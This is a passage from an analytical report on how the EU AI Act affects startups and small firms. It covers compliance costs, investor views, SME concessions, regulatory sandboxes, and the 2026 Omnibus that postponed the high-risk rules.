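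Civil society groups in the 2025 study objected to the way companies framed the question. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights organisation, pointed out that nobody yet knows how the Act will work in practice, and asked what kind of innovation it was supposedly stifling, and for whom. This is a fair objection to most of the evidence here, because the surveys record a loss whenever a startup says it will drop a high-risk product, whether that product was a useful diagnostic tool or a hiring filter that nobody had tested for discrimination.

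### Investment and relocation

Liebl and Klein also surveyed 15 venture capital firms in late 2022. Of those who answered the question on competitiveness, 73% (about 11 people) expected the Act to weaken European AI startups. The investors said a high-risk label would make them less likely to invest and would lower a startup's valuation. Only 60% had looked at the Act before, and only superficially. Liebl and Klein had told them in the questionnaire that about 38% of startups would be high-risk and another 17% might be, which is more than the survey's final results support.

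One investment firm said it had already moved its first major high-risk AI investment from the EU to the US because of the risk of "this kind of regulations". In the DIGITALEUROPE interviews a few months later, Jonas Andrulis of the German AI company Aleph Alpha said investors were pushing the company to put the US market first. He expected to do so without abandoning Europe altogether. Most of the other firms interviewed did not consider moving practical.

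The European Commission argued in 2021 that investment had no reason to leave, because the requirements apply to any company that sells a high-risk system in the EU, including American ones, and not to European companies that sell only in America. The argument is legally sound, since a startup that moves its headquarters to Delaware and keeps its European customers gains nothing under the Act. But it doesn't cover the choice Andrulis described, in which the company stays where it is and launches its product somewhere else first. European customers then get the product later, and a survey about relocation would miss this delay.

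Funding data can't yet show whether investors have followed through. The appliedAI Institute compared how much German startups had raised and found no sign that investors treated high-risk firms differently. On average, high-risk startups had raised €7.2 million and low-risk ones €5.7 million, although a few very large deals pull both averages up. But the data dates from July 2024, a month before the Act entered into force.

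None of these surveys and interview studies systematically measures what startups have spent on the Act, how long it has delayed their products or how many have left. In the funding data, the median startup had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total, depending on its risk tier. A ten-person firm with that much funding would spend 5–13% of it on the first-year cost of €130,000–185,000 for a self-assessed system.

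## Relief for small firms: lighter rules, sandboxes and more time

The European Union has tried to lighten this burden by making some duties cheaper to meet, through simpler paperwork and lower fees, and by postponing the most expensive ones. Postponement gives firms longer to find the money but leaves most of the cost in place.

### Cheaper compliance

The Act has contained concessions for SMEs since 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, widened one of them and extended others to small mid-caps, the firms just above the SME limits. According to the European Commission, this makes compliance easier for another 8,250 companies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that only some of the concessions were extended.

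| Concession | What it makes cheaper | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | Writing up the system | Yes | Since 2026 |
| Simplified parts of the QMS | Setting up and running procedures | Since 2026; before that, only microenterprises | No |
| Reduced conformity assessment fees | The notified body's bill | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fines | Breaking the rules | Yes | Since 2026, except for prohibited practices |
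| Free places and priority in national sandboxes | Advice and testing | Yes | No |
| Priority in a future EU-level sandbox | Advice and testing | Since 2026 | Since 2026 |

The amended text gives small mid-caps priority access only to the EU-level sandbox, which doesn't exist yet. But Orrick and ACT, a trade group for small tech firms, both list priority access to sandboxes among the gains for these companies.

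The documentation relief is a simplified form that the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The form must still cover everything the Act requires in the documentation, so it reduces the writing but not the testing and data work that a firm has to document. In the 2021 study by Renda and colleagues, documents and record-keeping made up €4,390 of the €29,277 compliance cost for one system. Halving that item would save about €2,200.

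A small firm could save a significant amount of money on its quality management system (QMS). Until 2026, only microenterprises could meet parts of this duty in a simplified way, which excluded the ten-person firm with the ranking software. That firm now qualifies, provided it has no "partner" or "linked" enterprises. Under the EU definition, a company that owns 25% or more of a startup usually counts as a partner, although a venture capital fund can own up to half without counting as one. A startup that took money from a large corporate investor may therefore lose the concession.

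Nobody can yet say how much firms will save by simplifying the QMS, because the Commission's guidelines will specify which parts they may simplify, and the law sets no deadline for those guidelines. If the ten-person firm could manage with a quarter of a compliance post instead of a full one, it would save about €47,000 a year. A separate rule already required every provider's QMS to be proportionate to the size of the firm. The Omnibus only added explicit mention of SMEs and small mid-caps to that rule, which still requires the same rigour and level of protection from every provider.

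Lower assessment fees help only firms that need a notified body, which the ranking-software firm does not. The Act doesn't fix the size of the reduction, and a discount helps little if no notified body has time. ACT warns that there are too few notified bodies for the many assessments to come. The Omnibus lets bodies already approved under product laws assess high-risk AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

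For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to SMEs. For a startup with a turnover of €1 million, the maximum is therefore €30,000, which is less than compliance would cost it in the first year. Ignoring the rules could still cost the startup more, because the authorities can also order a product off the market, and a company with one product may not survive that.

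### How a sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a firm develops or tests an AI system with guidance from the authority that will later enforce the law. Participation is voluntary. The marked-up Act from Osborne Clarke sets out the stages:

1. The firm applies, alone or together with a future customer. The Commission's detailed rules must ensure that the authority answers within three months and that SMEs pay nothing, apart from exceptional costs.
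2. The firm and the authority agree a plan with objectives, conditions, methods and a timeframe. If the firm wants to test on real people, the plan covers that too.
3. The firm develops and tests the system while the authority explains what the law requires. The data protection authority takes part if the system uses personal data. If a serious risk appears that nobody can effectively reduce, the authority can stop the test.
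4. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did and what came of it. On request, it also certifies the activities the firm completed successfully.

The authority may not fine a participant for breaching the AI Act if the firm keeps to the plan and follows the guidance in good faith. The same protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, but only if the authority responsible for them was actively involved and gave guidance.

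A participant remains liable for any damage its tests cause to others and still needs a conformity assessment. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the exit report "positively into account" and speed up their procedures "to a reasonable extent". This could shorten the wait for a medical device maker. The ranking-software firm has no outside assessor to wait for, so the report would mainly serve as evidence if an authority later inspected it.

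Startups also object that sandboxes bring no paying customers. Sandboxes are for systems not yet on the market, and a company with a year of funding left may prefer to have its engineers work on making a sale.

A firm can also test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox. It submits a plan to the authority and may start if it hears nothing within 30 days, unless national law requires explicit approval. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six. The people involved must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. The Omnibus extended this route from the uses listed in Annex III to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

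### Twelve systems in Spain

Few startups can use a sandbox so far. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had one operating. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had announced one, and 16 had not said what they planned. The Spanish sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems. If all 27 countries matched that, the EU would have 324 places. By comparison, the appliedAI Institute found 142 startups with a high-risk use on one German list.

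The Omnibus gave countries another year, until 2 August 2027, to have a sandbox running. A firm that applied that day could wait until early November for an answer, a month before the high-risk duties begin for Annex III systems. Sandboxes in the slower countries will come too late to help hiring and credit startups meet that first deadline.

An EU-level sandbox is unlikely to fill the gap. The Omnibus allows the Commission's AI Office to set one up but doesn't require it to, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) planned it only from 2028. It would admit systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. A typical startup that builds on someone else's model would not qualify. ACT expects the sandbox to help its members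 in health and financial technology, but calls access "a promise, not yet a guarantee". Even that may be optimistic for health startups, because the same-company category excludes AI in medical devices.

Most of the evidence that sandboxes work comes from financial technology, where the United Kingdom started the first one in 2016. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that these sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment. Some of the extra investment might have come anyway, because regulators admit promising firms. Marcelin also cites a World Bank warning that added administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

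Spain's experience suggests that sandboxes can also help firms that don't get a place in one. In December 2025 its AI authority, AESIA, drew on the country's sandbox to publish compliance guidelines, which firms outside the programme can read too. It is less clear how well one country's advice applies in another. Marcelin warns that firms may shop around for the least strict sandbox, and Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, recommended common procedures across the EU.

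### "Stop the clock"

In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. In a separate letter, startup founders and investors also asked for a pause and warned of inconsistent enforcement across member states. On 4 July a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, ruled out any pause or grace period.

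The duties for general-purpose models began that August. The Commission reversed its position on the high-risk rules within five months. On 19 November 2025, it proposed starting them only once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, but no later than 16 months after the original date for Annex III uses and 12 months after the original date for AI in regulated products. In the final law, the Parliament and the Council kept those latest start dates but dropped the link to standards.

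The European Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026) records Parliament's vote on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems.

The Omnibus also removes some duplicate work for AI in regulated products. A manufacturer that already has a quality management system under a product law can add the AI Act's requirements to it. Meeting the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal protection, so that AI Act duties can be lifted there. These changes do little for a startup that sells hiring software, because its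 software isn't part of a regulated product.

The European Commission estimated that the AI proposal would save €297–433 million, but did not say over what period. That is surprisingly large, given that in 2021 the Commission put the whole cost of the high-risk rules at €100–500 million for 2025. The savings may cover several years, or come partly from the AI literacy duty, which applies to far more companies than the high-risk rules. Otherwise, the Commission must now believe that compliance costs much more than it estimated in 2021.

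The size-based simplifications account for at least €225 million in annual savings, according to Eunews (2025). If all of it went to the 8,250 newly covered companies, each would save about €27,000 a year, roughly four times the Commission's earlier figure for the cost of bringing a system into compliance. The saving per company would be lower if existing SMEs share in it. The estimate is also for the proposal, and the final law presumably saves less because it kept more of the literacy and registration duties.

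### Does waiting save small firms money?

The case for the delay is that the technical standards are late and complying without them costs more, so waiting saves money, especially for small firms.

The standards are late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The European Union says in the preamble to the Omnibus that delays in standards, guidance and the setting up of national authorities together made the burden "heavier than expected".

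Complying without harmonised standards plausibly also costs more, although the preamble includes no estimate. The ranking-software firm has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears. Providers of biometric systems face a more definite extra cost, because without standards or the Commission's substitute specifications they have to pay a notified body.

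Whether waiting saves money depends on the type of cost. Delay only postpones a one-off expense, such as writing the first set of procedures. ACT, which had lobbied for relief, says the cost of compliance "doesn't change just because the deadline moved". It puts that cost in the hundreds of thousands of euros per product and attributes the estimate to the Commission, but the Commission's own figure was €6,000–7,000. A firm that hires its compliance officer 16 months later does save 16 months of salary. At the 2021 study's figure of €62,400 a year, that is €83,200 for a full post or €20,800 for a quarter of one. A startup may also have raised more money by then.

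Cautious firms will have saved less than this. From November 2025 until late July 2026, a provider of hiring software had to prepare for an August deadline that would probably be postponed but still legally applied. A firm that prepared for that deadline had already spent much of the money when the delay became final. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, advises clients not to treat the new dates as a reason to wait, because the duties are unchanged and the work takes considerable time.

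The saving also depends on the standards arriving well before December 2027. Under the original proposal, the rules could have started early only if the Commission confirmed that support was available, though the final date would have applied regardless. The fixed dates are easier to plan around, but they offer no protection if the standards are delayed again. Under the preamble, the Commission only "should ensure" that support is in place in due time.

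### Who pays for the delay

The delay takes away part of the lead held by firms that prepared early, such as Empion, the recruitment technology firm. Its rivals may have done nothing so far, and they now have another 16 months to comply instead of having to do so in 2026. Empion can still advertise its compliance, and nervous customers may pay for that.

The delay also prolongs uncertainty. Lawmakers moved the deadline less than a week before it fell due, so they may find it hard to convince anyone that the new one is firm. A startup that expects a second delay will put off the work, and if it is wrong, it will have to do everything in a hurry.

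The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act is overregulation, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that the EU has mainly given itself more time. Her criticism is fair for the dates and the rule on proportionate quality management, but it may prove too harsh for the simplified quality management system for all SMEs if the Commission's guidelines are generous. Graux and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the Act's overlap with the EU's data protection, cybersecurity and platform laws. They think the combined burden may hit SMEs and startups harder than multinationals, and delaying one of those laws does little to reduce it.

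Civil society groups object on behalf of the people these systems assess. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that under the proposals a person "could be denied a loan because of a biased AI model" without knowing it. Discrimination and data protection law still apply in the meantime, but they mostly help people who suspect that something went wrong, while the AI Act would make the provider look for bias before selling the product. Norwood also criticised looser rules on the use of sensitive data. The critics partly succeeded on that point, since the Parliament and the Council restored the requirement that using such data to detect bias be strictly necessary, according to Lewis Silkin.

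The European Commission argued that its proposal would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the same systems would face the same requirements. This is true of systems first sold after the new dates, but the argument leaves out everyone scored by a hiring or credit system during the extra 16 months, and some people scored later.

Article 111 exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus preamble, one unit sold in time covers all later units of the same type and model. By moving the compliance date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027, lawmakers also extended the exemption to every such system launched between those dates. A startup that launches in January 2028 will have to comply from its first sale, while an established rival can keep selling an older product to new customers without complying.

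How long this advantage lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. The preamble to the 2024 Act equates this with "substantial modification", which covers changes the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment. A system sold before the deadline never had a conformity assessment, so there is no obvious baseline for judging later changes. Until the Commission or a court settles this, a provider with an exempt product has a reason to avoid redesigning it, even if that would make it fairer or safer.
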